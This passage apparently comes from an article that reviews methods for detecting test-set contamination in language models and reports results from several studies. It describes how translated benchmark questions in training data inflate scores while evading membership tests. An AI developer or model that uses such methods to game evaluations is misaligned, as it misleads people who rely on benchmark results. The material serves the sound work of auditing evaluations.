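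Other studies report much better results, but often because they compare old training text with newer text. Braun cites work in which a program could tell such texts apart without using the model, because their subjects and styles differed. Another method checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test in its published order than with its questions shuffled. This can reveal training on the complete test file, but not on reworded questions or single questions on separate pages.

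*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, which measures how predictable each item in a dataset is to a model, first alone and then with another item from the same dataset placed before it. The extra item usually helps if the model was not trained on the dataset, but if the model has memorized the dataset, it adds little and can disrupt recall. The contamination score is the share of items that become less predictable.

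On models with known training data, these scores were higher for a randomly chosen seen dataset than for a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. However, the unseen datasets came out after the models' training data, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. The researchers partly addressed this by fine-tuning models on datasets the models had not seen, which raised the scores above 90%.

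The method needs the probability the model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't provide. It also works only on whole datasets and cannot identify which questions leaked, because after a model had trained on some MMLU questions, the method gave high scores to other MMLU questions too. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data, because very similar text has the same effect. Some unseen datasets scored as high as 60%.

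Braun tried a third approach, training a simple classifier to recognize familiar text from a model's internal activity. The only apparently significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. After Braun accounted for uncertainty in a correction the method requires, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and the result was inconclusive. The method also failed to detect contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions.

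Translation can defeat some of these checks. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on English practice questions and added Arabic translations of none, some or all of the MMLU test questions. They then gave the models the original English test:

| Model | No translated questions | All translated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
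| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

All four models improved, but a membership test on the English questions did no better than chance for any of them. A second test, which shuffled the answer options to check whether a model had memorized their original positions, gave a clear signal mainly for Llama.

Abbas and colleagues had more success comparing answers across languages. The share of questions that Qwen answered the same way in English, Arabic and French rose from 9% to 80% when half the translated test was in its training data. But Mistral, which gained the most on the English test, became only slightly more consistent. A model can also be consistent without having trained on the test, since one that always chose option A would give the same answer in every language.

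The experiment doesn't show that any developer's training data contains translated tests. Fine-tuning on a small set affects a model more than the same text would among trillions of tokens. The models that saw more translated questions also had more practice with multiple-choice questions in general. The effect was inconsistent on a second test, which supplies a passage containing the answer, and Mistral's score collapsed after training on the full translation.

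If the training data is open, an auditor can look for such leaks directly by translating the test and searching the corpus for the translation. Exact search would find only translations with the same wording, but soft search would allow for some differences between translators, provided the language has suitable word vectors.
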